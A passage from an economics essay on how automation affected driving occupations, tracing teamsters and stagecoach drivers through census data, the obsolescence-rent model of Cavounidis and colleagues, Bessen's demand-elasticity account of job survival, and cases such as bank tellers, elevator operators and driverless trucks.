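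The middle definition covers the crews who carried passengers through the streets in any vehicle, horse-drawn or not, including streetcars. Motormen drove the streetcars and conductors collected the fares. The definition includes conductors because many bus drivers later did both jobs. In 1910 there were 56,000 motormen and 57,000 conductors, which brings the total to 174,000. Some of that year's 46,000 motor drivers also belong here, but nobody recorded how many drove cars and how many drove trucks, so the total lies between 174,000 and 220,000. It is probably near the top of that range, because cars outnumbered trucks by about 46 to one. In 1970 there were 239,000 bus drivers, 158,000 taxi drivers and chauffeurs, and 10,000 conductors.

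The broad definition adds everyone who moved goods by road: teamsters, truck drivers and deliverymen. It still leaves out train crews.

Dividing each total by the number of all workers in the same year gives drivers' share of the workforce. For the broad definition in 1910, that is 856,000 ÷ 37,291,000, or 2.3%.

| Definition | 1910 | Share of all workers | 1970 | Share of all workers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
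| Narrow: drives horses to carry passengers | 61,000 | 0.16% | 8,000 at most | 0.01% at most |
| Middle: carries passengers through the streets in any vehicle | 174,000 to 220,000 | 0.47% to 0.59% | 407,000 | 0.50% |
| Broad: carries passengers or goods by road or street | 856,000 | 2.3% | 2,519,000 | 3.1% |

On the narrow definition, the job died out. On the middle definition, the number of workers roughly doubled, as did the workforce as a whole. Their share of the workforce rose to about 0.7% in 1950, then fell back to about where it had started. The 1970 figure is slightly low because it omits subway and streetcar motormen, who numbered 8,000 in 1960. On the broad definition, the number of drivers nearly tripled and their share of the workforce grew by about a third.

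All three rows are correct, and the choice among them depends on what counts as the same job. Someone could cite the first row to argue that machines destroy occupations, or the third to argue that work survives machines.

The growth in the third row came almost entirely from hauling goods. Truck drivers and deliverymen made up 84% of the broad total in 1970. Passenger driving, which was the stagecoach driver's work, only kept pace with the workforce. The teamster is therefore a more natural predecessor of the truck driver, and a comparison that starts with the stagecoach attributes growth to passenger driving that took place mostly in freight.

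The broad share also stopped rising earlier than the comparison of 1910 with 1970 suggests. It had reached about 3.7% by 1940, was still 3.7% in 1960, and then fell. Measured from 1940, driving grew with the economy for twenty years and then fell behind it.

Including train crews in the count would make the growth in driving jobs look smaller. They were already numerous in 1910, and railway jobs generally declined in the following decades, while trucks and cars took business from the railways. The number of railroad conductors, for example, fell from 66,000 in 1910 to 40,000 by 1970.

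### Work that a count of drivers leaves out

Horse transport also employed many people who did not drive. In England and Wales in 1861, PastPlace's table has about 94,000 men who drove horses on the roads, including private coachmen. It also has about 43,000 grooms, horsekeepers and jockeys, 6,000 farriers and veterinary surgeons, 14,000 saddlers and harness-makers, 15,000 coachmakers and 25,000 wheelwrights. These supporting trades total about 103,000 people, more than one for each driver, even without the country's 86,000 blacksmiths. Not all of them worked for road transport, since wheelwrights also made farm carts and some of the jockeys rode racehorses. But a count of drivers alone misses roughly half of the people whose work depended on horse traffic.

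American hostlers show how quickly such jobs could disappear. The 1870 census counted 17,586 hostlers. There were 63,000 hostlers and stablehands by 1910, but only 19,000 by 1920. The number of blacksmiths, forgemen and hammermen fell from 238,000 in 1910 to 26,000 in 1970, according to the U.S. Census Bureau, though shoeing horses was only part of their work.

Motor vehicles also needed supporting workers. The same tables list 378,000 attendants at service stations and car parks in 1960 and 938,000 car mechanics in 1970, but none of the three definitions includes either group. Counting the trades around the vehicle would increase both the loss in the horse economy and the gain in the motor economy, so the effect on the total is unclear. The change in the number of drivers is only part of what happened to people who made their living from road transport.

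The largest omission is unpaid driving. In 1910 the United States had one paid motor driver for every ten registered vehicles, and by 1920 it had fewer than one for every thirty. Early car owners often employed a chauffeur, as carriage owners had employed a coachman, but within a few years most drove themselves. There were about 3.5 million trucks in 1929, and the 1930 census counted 972,000 bus, taxi and truck drivers. Even if all of them had driven trucks, more than two-thirds of the country's trucks would have had no driver by occupation. Farmers, builders and shopkeepers presumably drove most of the rest, and the census counted them under those occupations.

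Suppose, as a rough assumption, that each of the 23 million cars on the road in 1929 was driven for half an hour a day. That comes to 11.5 million hours of driving a day, the equivalent of about 1.4 million people working eight-hour shifts. There were fewer than a million paid motor drivers in 1930.

Occupation tables record none of this, because they count only work done for pay or profit. A family that travelled by stagecoach paid for a driver through its fares. The same family with a car did the driving itself, so that part of the coachman's work left the labour market. Even the broad definition, which shows the most growth, therefore understates how much driving people did and overstates how much of it became somebody's job. For a worker who is paid for a task, it makes little difference whether a machine takes the task over or makes it easy enough for customers to do themselves.

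## What happened to the horse drivers themselves

As American teamsters' jobs disappeared in the 1920s, motor driving jobs multiplied. But only about one in ten of the teamsters who left for other work in that decade was driving a truck or tractor by 1930. More of them became labourers or farmers.

That figure comes from Cavounidis and colleagues, who followed individual men from one census to the next. They released the study in September 2023 and revised it heavily in September 2024. Cavounidis (2025) still listed it as a working paper in an August 2025 CV.

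### Why pay can rise in a dying trade

Workers usually hear about a machine years before it takes their jobs and can act on the news. The researchers modeled what should happen in the meantime.

In the model, a working life has two halves. People choose an occupation in the first half and, in the simplest version, have to keep it in the second. An occupation's pay falls as more people join it. A machine may arrive that permanently lowers what employers will pay for any given number of workers. Everyone knows this could happen, but nobody knows when. The chance that it happens before the next half-career is a constant, λ.

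A young person joins the occupation if

(pay now − d) + δ × (expected later pay − d) > 0

Pay here means the amount above what other work would bring. The term d is the person's dislike of the job, expressed in money, and δ is a fraction that gives later pay less weight than present pay. Expected later pay is

λ × (pay if the machine has arrived) + (1 − λ) × (pay if it has not)

Suppose, with invented numbers and leaving out d and δ, that other jobs pay $10 a week and that there is a one-half chance that trucks will arrive by mid-career and cut teamsters' pay to $6. If teamsters also earn $10 now, a young man who becomes one can expect $10 a week in the first half of his career and an average of $8 in the second, so he does better elsewhere. As young men stay away, employers run short of teamsters and offer more. Young men will join again only at about $11.33, because 11.33 + ½ × 11.33 +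 ½ × 6 comes to about 20, which matches the $10 a week another job would pay in each half.

Cavounidis and his co-authors call the extra $1.33 an *obsolescence rent*. Economists use "rent" for income above what a person could earn elsewhere, and this one compensates people for learning a trade that may soon be worth little.

The same offer looks better to a man of fifty, who has only one half-career left. If trucks have not come yet and he is free to change jobs, he compares $11.33 with $10 and becomes a teamster.

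The model has three stages. Before anyone foresees the machine, employment is at its highest and pay is ordinary. Once people expect the machine but before it arrives, a stage the researchers call "anticipatory dread", employment is lower, pay is higher and the workforce is older. When the machine arrives, pay falls below its new long-run level because too many people are stuck in the trade, then recovers a little as they retire. Kevin Lang, one of the researchers, told Horowitz-Ghazi (2024) of NPR that people often take good pay as proof that an occupation is healthy, when it can mean that workers don't expect the job to last.

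Some of this aging would happen even without any rent, because young people avoid a shrinking trade and older workers stay where their skills are worth most. But neither reason explains why a fifty-year-old would join, so the best test of the model is whether older men took up a trade that the young were avoiding.

The prediction that older workers will outnumber younger ones also requires that changing jobs be possible but not easy. If everyone could switch at will, nobody would risk getting stuck and employers would not have to pay a premium. Older men could not join the occupation if switching were impossible.

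### Following men from one census to the next

To test the model on teamsters, the researchers had to date each stage. Thomas Edison had said in 1895 that it was "only a question of time" before motors drove the trucks in large cities, but fifteen years later horses still did nearly all local haulage. The researchers found 11 articles on motor trucks in *Scientific American* from 1901 to 1910, only six of which were about anything recognisable as a truck, and 96 from the following decade. They put the start of the dread at about 1910 and the shock at about 1919, when army trucks were reaching the civilian market. These dates are judgements, and the model fits them only loosely because it assumes a constant chance of trucks taking over, while the actual chance rose quickly through the 1910s.

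For the men themselves, they relied on a project that links the complete census returns of 1900, 1910, 1920 and 1930. Its researchers match a man's entry in one census with his entry ten years later, using details such as his name, age and birthplace. From these pairs Cavounidis and colleagues calculated two rates for men of each age:

- The *entry rate* is the share of men in other jobs who had become teamsters ten years later.
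- The *retention rate* is the share of teamsters who were still teamsters ten years later, among those who still had a job of any kind.

They then divided each rate by the rate for men of the same age between 1900 and 1910, when there were hardly any trucks.

Men who were 20 in 1910 were only about 66% as likely to become horse drivers by 1920 as men who were 20 in 1900 had been by 1910. Those who were already horse drivers were about 80% as likely to stay. Both figures generally rose with age and passed 100% for the oldest men, who were therefore joining the trade more often than before trucks became a threat. The simpler account can't easily explain this. In the 1920s, after the shock, entry and retention fell below the earlier level at every age, mostly with the largest drops among the young.

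To check whether older men had become less willing to change jobs in general, the researchers looked at labourers, the group that supplied the most new teamsters, and found little of the same pattern. Labourers' rates barely varied with age, except that entry rose modestly with age during the 1910s.

A harder problem is that the trade had already aged a little between 1900 and 1910, before trucks were serious competition. Something other than trucks may have caused this, or young men may already have been wary of entering the trade because of trucks. In the second case, the baseline already includes some of the effect and the study understates it.

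In the 2023 version, Cavounidis and colleagues also looked at dressmakers and milliners (hat-makers), who lost their work to factories and department stores. Employment in these trades outside factories stopped growing between 1900 and 1910 and collapsed over the next decade, and the workforce aged similarly. They had no pay figures for these women. The 2024 version replaced the case with a test on modern occupations.

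### Where the leavers went

The linked records also show what former teamsters did next. The percentages below are shares of the men who left for other work, and the ages appear to be the men's ages at the end of each decade.

| Decade and age | Truck or tractor driver | Labourer | Farmer (owner or tenant) | Manager or proprietor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1910–20, aged 26–35 | 5.3 | 12.4 | 15.0 | 5.2 |
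| 1910–20, aged 36–45 | 4.3 | 14.2 | 20.5 | 6.6 |
| 1910–20, aged 46–55 | 3.3 | 18.6 | 21.6 | 7.1 |
| 1910–20, aged 56–65 | 2.1 | 21.7 | 22.5 | 7.4 |
| 1920–30, aged 26–35 | 12.8 | 15.3 | 9.4 | 6.0 |
| 1920–30, aged 36–45 | 11.2 | 17.8 | 14.5 | 8.1 |
| 1920–30, aged 46–55 | 8.3 | 22.5 | 17.2 | 8.2 |
| 1920–30, aged 56–65 | 4.9 | 24.9 | 19.0 | 7.7 |

The rest went into many other occupations. In the 1920s truck driving was the second most common destination for the youngest men, after labouring, but for the oldest it came well behind labouring and farming. Cavounidis and Lang gave two reasons for such a pattern in earlier work. An older worker has fewer years to earn back the cost of retraining, and he has more invested in his old skills, so he moves to the work closest to them.

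Experience with horses and wagons helped men move into truck driving. Of the labourers aged 26 to 35 who changed occupation in the 1920s, 5.6% became truck or tractor drivers, less than half the share among teamsters of that age. Among men aged 56 to 65, the shares were 0.9% for labourers and 4.9% for teamsters. Teamsters knew the streets and how to load, and employers evidently valued that.

Even so, former teamsters could have filled only a small part of the new driving jobs. If all 351,000 teamsters of 1920 had left the trade and a tenth of them had become truck drivers, they would have filled about 35,000, or 5%, of the 687,000 jobs that motor driving gained in the 1920s.

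The true number could be higher, because the researchers probably counted some of the truck drivers of 1930 as teamsters. A man who had swapped his horses for a truck at the same firm could therefore appear not to have changed occupation. Even if twice as many men had made the switch, roughly nine in ten of the added jobs would still have gone to other people. The linking can also create job changes that never happened, by joining the records of two men with similar names.

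### Pay before and after the trucks

The census did not ask people what they earned until 1940, so the pay figures come from the Bureau of Labor Statistics, which published union scales (the rates unions had agreed with employers) by trade and city. Cavounidis and colleagues compared the weekly scale for drivers of two-horse teams with scales in trades that had paid similar wages in the 1890s, including carpentry, painting and building labour. Their data cover Boston, Chicago, New York, St. Louis and San Francisco from 1913 to 1931. Because they compared trades within the same city and year, anything that raised all pay in a city equally does not affect the comparison.

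By 1919 teamsters' relative pay was 8.1% above its 1913–16 level. Over the next year it fell 19.8%, to more than a tenth below the 1913–16 level, and it had not clearly recovered by 1931. A teamster did not necessarily take home fewer dollars in 1920 than in 1919, because wages in general were rising fast and relative pay would fall if carpenters' and painters' wages rose faster than teamsters' did.

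The rise and fall match the model, but this evidence is weaker than the evidence on age. Even counting members in other occupations, the union's membership in 1920 was less than 30% of the number of teamsters. Over half of its early members were in Chicago, where some commentators thought it highly corrupt. Leaving Chicago out doesn't change the result, but the figures still cover only union rates in big cities. The 8.1% rise is only marginally statistically significant. There are also no comparable figures for 1901 to 1912, so the series has no years clearly before the dread began.

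Timing is the biggest difficulty. Teamsters' relative pay began to climb in 1917, seven years after the dread supposedly started and the year the United States entered the war. The researchers admit that wartime haulage may have raised demand for teamsters. They checked railway freight and found that tonnage was flat from 1916 to 1920 except for a dip in 1919, which counts against a simple boom. But rail tonnage is a rough guide to how much work there was in city streets. The pattern also does not hold when they compare teamsters with building labourers alone, which is awkward because labouring was the most common move for men leaving the trade in the 1920s.

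If the model is right, the measured loss depends on the starting year. The number of teamsters fell by 58% between 1910 and 1930 but by only 49% between 1920 and 1930, because some men had already left or decided not to join by 1920. Measuring pay from 1919 would instead overstate the loss, because fear of trucks had helped push pay to a peak that year.

### Did slow change spare the teamsters?

Defenders of the stagecoach argument can reply that a trade may shrink without many people losing their jobs, because employers don't replace workers who leave or retire. If young men saw trucks coming and chose other work, while older men finished their careers driving horses, few people suffered much.

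The census records fit this account fairly well. Many men seem to have passed through teaming on the way to something else. Most of those who joined it from other jobs had been labourers, farmhands or farmers, and many who left went back to the same kinds of work. In the linked records, about 60,000 men left for other jobs in the 1910s and about the same number in the 1920s. Because the trade was smaller by then, the rate of leaving rose by about a fifth. But if the linking caught a similar share of men in both decades, most of the difference between the modest decline of the 1910s and the collapse of the 1920s came from fewer men entering the trade.

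Teamsters also had years of warning. A man who was 25 when Edison made his prediction was 50 by the time trucks took over, so he could have spent most of his working life driving horses.

We can learn much less from the linked records about how the men fared. A teamster who lost his job in 1921, spent a year out of work and was labouring by 1930 looks the same in them as one who left by choice. The retention rates also cover only men who had a job at the later census, so they leave out anyone who never worked again. That matters most for older workers. Cavounidis and his co-authors cite a 2023 study by James Bessen and others, who found clear harm to workers aged 50 and over when their employers automated, mainly because they ended up without work. If the same happened to teamsters, the retention rates would not show it.

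Slow change did not protect the men who stayed, either. They kept their jobs, but their pay suffered. Their relative pay was above its 1913–16 level for about three years, by at most 8%, and then below it for at least a decade. The early gains could not have made up for the later loss unless pay in 1913–16 already included substantial economic rent, and nobody has the figures to check. In the model, the premium is fair compensation, on average, for people who join a risky trade. That is less reassuring for a driver who joined in 1900, before he had any reason to ask for a premium.

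### Truck drivers and the driverless truck

Truck drivers may now be where teamsters were in 1910, and economists have looked for the same signs in present-day workers.

Cavounidis and colleagues first studied occupations in general. In 2013 Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne of Oxford University had estimated the probability that computers would displace each of 702 occupations by 2030. Cavounidis and colleagues matched these estimates to American survey data for the 301 largest occupations from 2005 to 2019. Employment in an occupation rated certain to be computerised grew 3.5% a year more slowly than in one rated at no risk, while weekly earnings grew about 0.4% a year faster. Its workforce also aged faster, but by less than a year over the whole period.

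If computers had already been taking over the work, employment and pay should both have fallen. Instead, employment fell while pay rose, which suggests that workers were avoiding these jobs. The pattern holds when the researchers include only occupations that were still growing before 2013, although the pay effect shrinks to about 0.2% a year. But the occupations that Frey and Osborne rated most at risk of automation were mostly badly paid, and pay at the bottom of the American labour market grew quickly in the later 2010s, partly because many states raised their minimum wages. That could explain some of the rise in pay even if fear of automation played no part.

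For truckers, the researchers found mixed evidence on pay and employment and clearer evidence on age. They compared male truck drivers in 2015–18 with those in 2005–06, using managers, cooks and supervisors as a comparison group. Entry by men aged 30 to 45 dropped sharply relative to that group, while most older men became more likely to enter. Men aged 46 to 56 became more likely to stay. Contrary to the model, entry by men of 30 and under fell barely more than in the comparison jobs. The researchers say it is too early to conclude that the dread has begun.

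Pay and working conditions could also keep people out of trucking. Belzer (2023) reports that truck drivers' compensation has fallen by about half since 1980, and that long hours and weeks away from home make the job unattractive. The industry was also complaining of a driver shortage before self-driving trucks existed. *When Is High Turnover Cheaper?* (2023) dates the complaints to soon after deregulation in 1980 and reports that earlier research traced them to high turnover at long-distance firms that employ only about a fifth of tractor-trailer drivers.

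*End of the Road?* (Salman, 2025), a working paper on exposure to driverless cars, provides the best evidence that fear itself plays a part. Waymo has opened its driverless taxi service one area at a time, so some people learned about the technology sooner than others. In California, the share of drivers with a Class A licence, which is required for tractor-trailers, fell by 0.6 to 1 percentage point in postal districts where Waymo operated, compared with other districts in the same county. That is a very large reaction to taxis, since the average share was only 2.8%. Neighbourhoods that get robotaxis may also be changing in other ways that push truckers out, although the two groups of districts had followed similar trends beforehand.

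To get around that problem, Salman turned to New York State, which had no Waymo service. Some districts there have many more Facebook friendships than others with people in the parts of Phoenix and San Francisco where the taxis ran. In districts with one standard deviation more of these ties, the Class A share of all licences issued was 0.23 percentage points lower, or 9% of the average. Among drivers aged 42 or under, the difference was 0.41 points. Ties to similar places without driverless cars had no significant effect. The result also did not hold for bus and local truck drivers, whose work involves more than steering. Salman acknowledges that young people may simply see more about driverless cars online.

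Nationally, drivers in more exposed areas worked about 12 minutes a week longer and earned slightly more, which fits both a premium for risk and an attempt to save before the work ran out. Households in exposed districts whose head had a driving or related job spent about $2.60 a month more on alcohol and tobacco. About half of those household heads were drivers, so the spending is a shaky measure of drivers' anxiety.

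Salman also calculates that if the New York result held for the whole country, there would be about 180,000 fewer truckers. That extrapolation is doubtful because the method compares districts with one another, and a job that a New Yorker turns down may go to someone from a less exposed place.

The fear may turn out to be exaggerated. D'Agostino (2026), in *Autonomous Trucking Combined with Appropriate Policy Could Increase Job Quality, Road Safety*, draws on interviews with 18 experts and concludes that people will keep lasting roles in trucking. But Sarah O'Connor warns in a column in The Straits Times that fear can help bring about what people are afraid of. If young people avoid trucking and wages rise, a firm undecided about driverless trucks has a stronger reason to buy them.

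## Why the driver's job survived the engine

Trucks ended the teamster's trade, but every truck still needed a driver. Automatic elevators needed no operator, so that occupation disappeared. An occupation can survive a new machine only if the machine leaves some of its tasks to people. Even then, the number of jobs depends on how much more customers buy once the work gets cheaper, and pay depends largely on how hard the remaining tasks are to learn.

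### What the engine took

The engine replaced the horses that pulled the wagon, but most of the coach or wagon driver's tasks remained.

| Task | With horses | With an engine |
|---|---|---|
| Feeding, grooming and stabling animals | Driver or hostler | Gone |
| Harnessing, pacing and resting the team | Driver | Gone |
| Pulling the load | Horses | Engine |
| Steering, braking and watching the road | Driver, with some help from the horses | Driver |
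| Knowing the route | Driver, and sometimes the horses | Driver |
| Loading, securing and unloading | Driver, often with helpers | Driver, often with helpers |
| Taking fares or orders, keeping to time, dealing with customers | Driver or a second crew member | Driver or a second crew member |
| Fuelling and minor repairs | None | Driver or mechanic |

The driver lost the tasks that involved the animals, kept the others and picked up a few new ones. Hostlers worked only with the animals, so they lost all their tasks.

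Steering may even have become a bigger part of the job. Autor and Thompson point out in *Beyond Job Displacement*, their essay on AI and human expertise, that before AI the main tools that could learn from experience were work animals. A milkman's horse that knew the round could walk on to the next house while the man carried bottles to the door, but a truck stayed where he had parked it. The engine was stronger than a horse but could not sense the road, so a person had to do all the steering.

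Railways, by contrast, had replaced most of the coachman's steering as well as the horses' pulling, because rails guide a train. One crew could also move as many passengers as a long line of coaches, so there was much less work per passenger. This is a second reason, besides the numbers, to see the truck driver as the successor of the teamster rather than the stagecoach driver.

The economist Bessen (2016), in *How Computer Automation Affects Occupations*, distinguishes partial automation, in which machines do some of an occupation's tasks, from complete automation, in which they do all of them. Complete automation always eliminates an occupation's jobs. Partial automation may not, even when machines do nearly all the work. During the nineteenth century, machines took over 98% of the labour of weaving a yard of cloth, but the number of weaving jobs rose. Each yard then took one-fiftieth as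 much labour, so the number of jobs would hold steady if people bought fifty times as much cloth. According to Bessen (2018), in *AI and Jobs*, consumption of cotton cloth grew a hundredfold over the century.

### How demand sets the number of jobs

Whether partial automation adds or removes jobs depends on how strongly customers respond to lower prices. Bessen derives the condition in a few steps. Let A be what one worker produces in an hour, L the hours of work that employers buy, and w the hourly wage. Output is

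q = A × L

If labour is the only cost and competition keeps prices in step with costs, the price is

p = w ÷ A

so the price halves when output per worker doubles. The *elasticity of demand*, e, is the percentage by which purchases rise when the price falls by one percent. If e is the same at every price, customers buy

q = k ÷ p^e

where k is a constant for the size of the market. Combining the three equations gives

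L = q ÷ A = (k ÷ w^e) × A^(e − 1)

If wages and the size of the market stay the same, employment is proportional to A^(e − 1). Suppose a new machine doubles A:

| Elasticity | Purchases | Jobs |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 2.83 times as many | up 41% |
| 1 | twice as many | unchanged |
| 0.5 | 1.41 times as many | down 29% |

The washer example in the first section follows the same rule. If halving the price triples sales, the elasticity is about 1.6, and if it raises sales by half, the elasticity is about 0.6.

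Bessen's model lets the elasticity of demand, e, change with the price. Employment changes by (e − 1)% for each 1% rise in output per worker, if the rise is small.

This assumes that firms pass their savings on to customers, but a firm with little competition may keep the savings as profit, and then customers have no reason to buy more. Wages are also rarely the only cost. If they are a share s of the cost, and the other costs stay the same, employment changes by about (s × e − 1)% for each 1% rise in output per worker. When wages are half the cost, the elasticity e has to exceed 2 for employment to grow.

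The engine also worked in drivers' favour by saving the cost of feeding and stabling horses, which could lower haulage prices without reducing the need for drivers. Shippers could switch from railways to trucks, so demand for trucking probably responded to price more strongly than demand for moving goods in general.

The driver counts are consistent with demand for transport that was elastic at first and less so later. Drivers' share of the workforce rose until about 1940, levelled off and then fell. But population and income were also growing, and the counts alone aren't enough to separate their effects from that of cheaper transport.

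### Textiles, steel and cars

Bessen has tested the idea on three American industries with long records. In each, employment grew for decades while output per worker rose quickly, then employment fell while output per worker kept rising.

His explanation starts from an idea the French engineer Jules Dupuit published in 1844, that people value some uses of a good more than others. Someone might pay a great deal for a first set of clothes but buy cloth for curtains only when it is cheap. While cloth is expensive, people can't afford most of its possible uses, and a price cut makes many of them affordable. Once cloth is cheap, people already use it for nearly everything they want, so another price cut increases sales only a little.

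To turn this into estimates, Bessen assumed that the values people put on different uses follow a lognormal distribution, a lopsided bell curve with a long tail of high values. He fitted the curve to each industry's history. The last two columns of the table below show the results of the jobs formula, using his elasticities, when output per worker rises 10%.

| Industry | Early elasticity | Late elasticity | Change in jobs, early | Change in jobs, late |
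|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cotton cloth | 2.13 (1810) | 0.02 (1995) | +11% | −9% |
| Steel | 3.49 (1860) | 0.16 (1982) | +27% | −8% |
| Cars | 6.77 (1910) | 0.15 (2007) | +73% | −8% |

The same improvement that would once have added jobs later removed them. The American industry that wove cotton and synthetic cloth had more than 300,000 production workers in 1958 and 16,000 by 2011. The number of production workers in steel fell from over 500,000 to 100,000.

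Bessen's curves closely match the record of demand, but this is weaker evidence for the model than it seems, because prices fell and purchases rose over most of the period, and many smooth curves would fit two steady trends. The model also leaves out close substitutes and new products. Foreign competition explains part of the later job losses, and employment falls below the model's predictions after 1995 in textiles and after 1982 in steel. Still, the shift from job growth to job decline is hard to explain without a change in demand, since output per worker rose in both periods and productivity alone cannot account for the shift.

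In Bessen's model, faster automation adds jobs faster when demand is elastic and workers still do part of the work, though people often assume that fast automation is more dangerous. Bessen limits this argument to the next ten or twenty years. After that, markets may become saturated, as the market for cloth did, or AI may completely replace people in more occupations, in which case demand for the product would no longer help them.

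### Bank tellers

The bank teller is the best-known modern case of a job that survived a machine built to do part of it. A branch of Chemical Bank on Long Island installed the first American automated teller machine (ATM) in 1969, according to Conversable Economist's *ATMs and a Rising Number of Bank Tellers* (2015). The machines took over much of the cash handling, but Econlife's *Creative Destruction From ATMs* (2015), which draws on Bessen's work, reports that the number of tellers rose from 500,000 in 1985 to 527,000 in 2002, while the number of ATMs rose from 60,000 to 352,000. In 2011 President Obama cited ATMs as an example of businesses needing fewer workers.

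ATMs made bank branches cheaper to run, so banks opened more of them. The average branch went from 21 tellers to 13, according to the article *Four Horsemen of Technological Change*. With 13 tellers per branch, banks needed about 62% more branches to employ the same number of tellers. The tellers who stayed spent more of their time selling the bank's products.

Cheaper branches were probably not the only reason bank employment grew. Bessen notes that deregulation contributed to a surge from the 1970s to the early 1980s, so some of the growth may have had little to do with ATMs.

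The number of bank tellers has also fallen steeply since 2010, which changes the story Bessen told. *Automated Teller Machine*, from the University of Michigan's Ford School, puts the number at about 600,000 in 2010. By 2025 it was 339,200, about 43% lower, and the Bureau of Labor Statistics, in *Tellers*, projects a further 13% fall to 294,500 by 2035. *The Case of the Vanishing Teller*, from the Burning Glass Institute, reports a smaller decline of nearly 30% since 2010. That implies a starting figure of roughly 490,000, so the sources evidently counted tellers differently. The institute also reports that job postings dropped by almost two-thirds.

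The Bureau of Labor Statistics attributes the decline in bank teller jobs mainly to online banking. Early ATMs had made it worthwhile for banks to open more branches. Now that customers can deposit a cheque by photographing it with a phone, many branches are unnecessary, and banks have been closing them. The bureau also expects better ATMs and video kiosks to reduce the number of tellers in each branch.

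The phone also shifted part of the teller's work to the customer, much as the private car made passengers their own drivers. Bessen does not count such changes as automation. His example is the airport check-in kiosk, which moves work from the airline's agent to the traveller without necessarily reducing the total. The distinction is useful for predicting job losses across an economy, but it does not help a teller whose branch has closed.

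### The elevator operator and the census list

Bessen also looked at what had happened by 2010 to the 271 occupations on the 1950 census list. He could attribute the decline and disappearance of only one, the elevator operator, largely to automation.

Operators controlled the elevator's speed, and many opened the doors by hand. Automatic elevators appeared in 1900, but passengers distrusted them. *Four Horsemen of Technological Change* puts the number of operators at more than 90,000 in the 1940s. New York's operators went on strike for higher pay in 1945. Building owners then turned to automatic elevators, which were common by 1960.

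Once passengers could press the button themselves, no task required an elevator operator. People kept riding elevators in enormous numbers, but those rides created no work for operators. Elastic demand can preserve an occupation only while each sale still needs some of its labour.

The finding that automation ended just one occupation gets a lot of attention, but it depends heavily on which occupations are listed and how the causes of their disappearance are classified. In Bessen's tally, as Fox News reports in *Machines have only completely stolen one US occupation since 1950*, another 32 occupations disappeared because demand for them fell, and five because technology made them obsolete. In total, 38 of about 270 occupations disappeared, or about one in seven.

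Bessen classes telegraph operators as obsolete rather than automated, because better ways of sending messages put them out of work and no machine took over operating telegraphs. By the same rule, the stagecoach driver would be a case of obsolescence, because passengers moved to the railway, even though people use the example to argue about automation.

The starting date also affects which lost occupations are counted. The Census Bureau moved hostlers into a general category for labourers in 1940, so a list from 1950 could not show their loss. An earlier list would have included more trades that depended on horses.

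An occupation can also stay on the list after losing most of its workers. Telephone operators once connected local calls by hand. *Automation and the Fate of Young Workers*, a study of what happened to operators when cities introduced dial telephones, found that 332 of about 3,000 American cities had begun switching to dial by 1940. In smaller cities the telephone company usually switched all its customers at once. Dialling automated the operator's central task, but the occupation did not disappear, so Bessen's tally does not include it. Elsewhere he mentions the falling number of telephone operators as an example of work passing to another occupation, receptionists.

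Bessen tried to avoid the errors that renaming causes by checking every 1950 occupation that later lists had renamed or merged into a broader group. This keeps a renamed occupation from being counted as one that disappeared, but someone still has to judge whether a small trade survives inside a larger category. His result is good evidence that machines rarely take over every task in an occupation, but poor evidence of how many people machines have displaced, because one category may hold a few thousand workers and another a million.

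### Which tasks remain, and what they pay

A surviving occupation can become better or worse paid. *Does automation replace experts or augment expertise?*, a 2024 lecture by David Autor and Neil Thompson of MIT, compares a crossing guard with an air traffic controller. Both keep traffic from colliding, but median annual pay in the United States is $36,370 for crossing guards and $137,380 for air traffic controllers. Nearly anyone could become a crossing guard after little training, but very few people could do the controller's job.

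*Expertise* (2025) argues that every job mixes expert tasks, which take special training, with inexpert ones that most adults can do. If a machine takes over the inexpert tasks, the worker spends more time on the expert ones. Fewer people qualify for the job, so pay rises and employment falls. If the machine takes over the expert tasks, more people qualify, so employment rises and pay falls.

Accounting clerks and inventory clerks illustrate the difference. In 1980 both did a lot of routine record-keeping that computers later took over, but the two jobs then diverged in employment and in average hourly pay, adjusted for inflation.

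| Occupation | Workers, 1980 | Workers, 2018 | Hourly pay, 1980 | Hourly pay, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accounting clerks | 1.62 million | 1.11 million | $13.07 | $18.17 |
| Inventory clerks | 0.538 million | 1.48 million | $14.30 | $12.43 |

Accounting software took over filing and basic arithmetic, leaving accounting clerks to investigate discrepancies and solve problems. Inventory systems and handheld scanners took over tracking and price calculations, the hardest part of the inventory clerk's job, and left mostly counting and stocking.

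Autor and Thompson tested the idea on 303 occupations. They compared official descriptions of each occupation's tasks from 1977 and 2018 to see which tasks had gone and which were new. They rated how expert a task was by the vocabulary of its description, on the theory that rare, field-specific words signal specialised knowledge. Occupations whose remaining tasks had become more expert tended to gain in pay and lose workers, relative to others. Occupations that simply gained more tasks tended to grow in both pay and employment.

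Other forces could produce the same pattern. Autor and Thompson acknowledge that the number of accounting clerks may have fallen because employers had as much bookkeeping as they wanted, which is the effect Bessen describes. Their model rules this out by assuming that the elasticity of demand is above one. The growth of online shopping must also have raised demand for people who count and stock goods, regardless of any change in the skill required.

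Their measure doesn't show how hard a task is for a machine, either. They say some inexpert tasks, such as boxing light items, require abilities at the frontier of what machines can do. Driving is similar. Most adults in rich countries learn it, so employers pay little extra for it, but engineers spent decades trying to automate it.

It is hard to say whether the engine removed expert or inexpert work from the driver's job. Managing a team of horses took experience, so removing that task should have let in more workers and lowered pay. But few people could drive a motor vehicle in 1910, so driving one was also expert work for a time. Drivers probably lost that advantage as millions of people learned to drive.

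Route knowledge is a clearer modern example. London's black-cab drivers must memorise the city's streets to get a licence, but satellite navigation lets a newcomer find the way without years of study. London now has nearly 15,000 black-cab drivers and 105,000 private-hire drivers, according to The Irish Times' *Robotaxis are coming for important jobs and immigrants will bear the brunt* (2026). Those totals don't show how much of the difference is due to navigation software, since ride-hailing apps also made private-hire cars easier to book.

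AI can help less skilled drivers in the same way. A reader commenting on *Four Horsemen of Technological Change* quotes a study of taxi drivers who used an AI tool that shortened the time they spent looking for passengers. Only low-skilled drivers gained, which narrowed their productivity gap with high-skilled drivers by 14%.

### Driverless vehicles

Steering was the most important task the engine left to people, and for years economists thought it was safe from computers. In 2003 David Autor, Frank Levy and Richard Murnane argued that computers replace people in routine tasks, which follow rules a programmer can write down. They classed truck driving as non-routine manual work, where they saw little scope for computers.

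The reasoning was sound for the software of the time. A driver can recognise that a child on the pavement is about to run into the road but can't state the rule they used. In 2014 Autor called this Polanyi's paradox, after the philosopher Michael Polanyi, and described how computer scientists were trying to get around it with machines that learn from examples. That approach worked for driving. In 2018 Bessen, who generally expects machines to automate only parts of jobs, made an exception for some driving and warehouse jobs, which he thought AI might soon automate completely.

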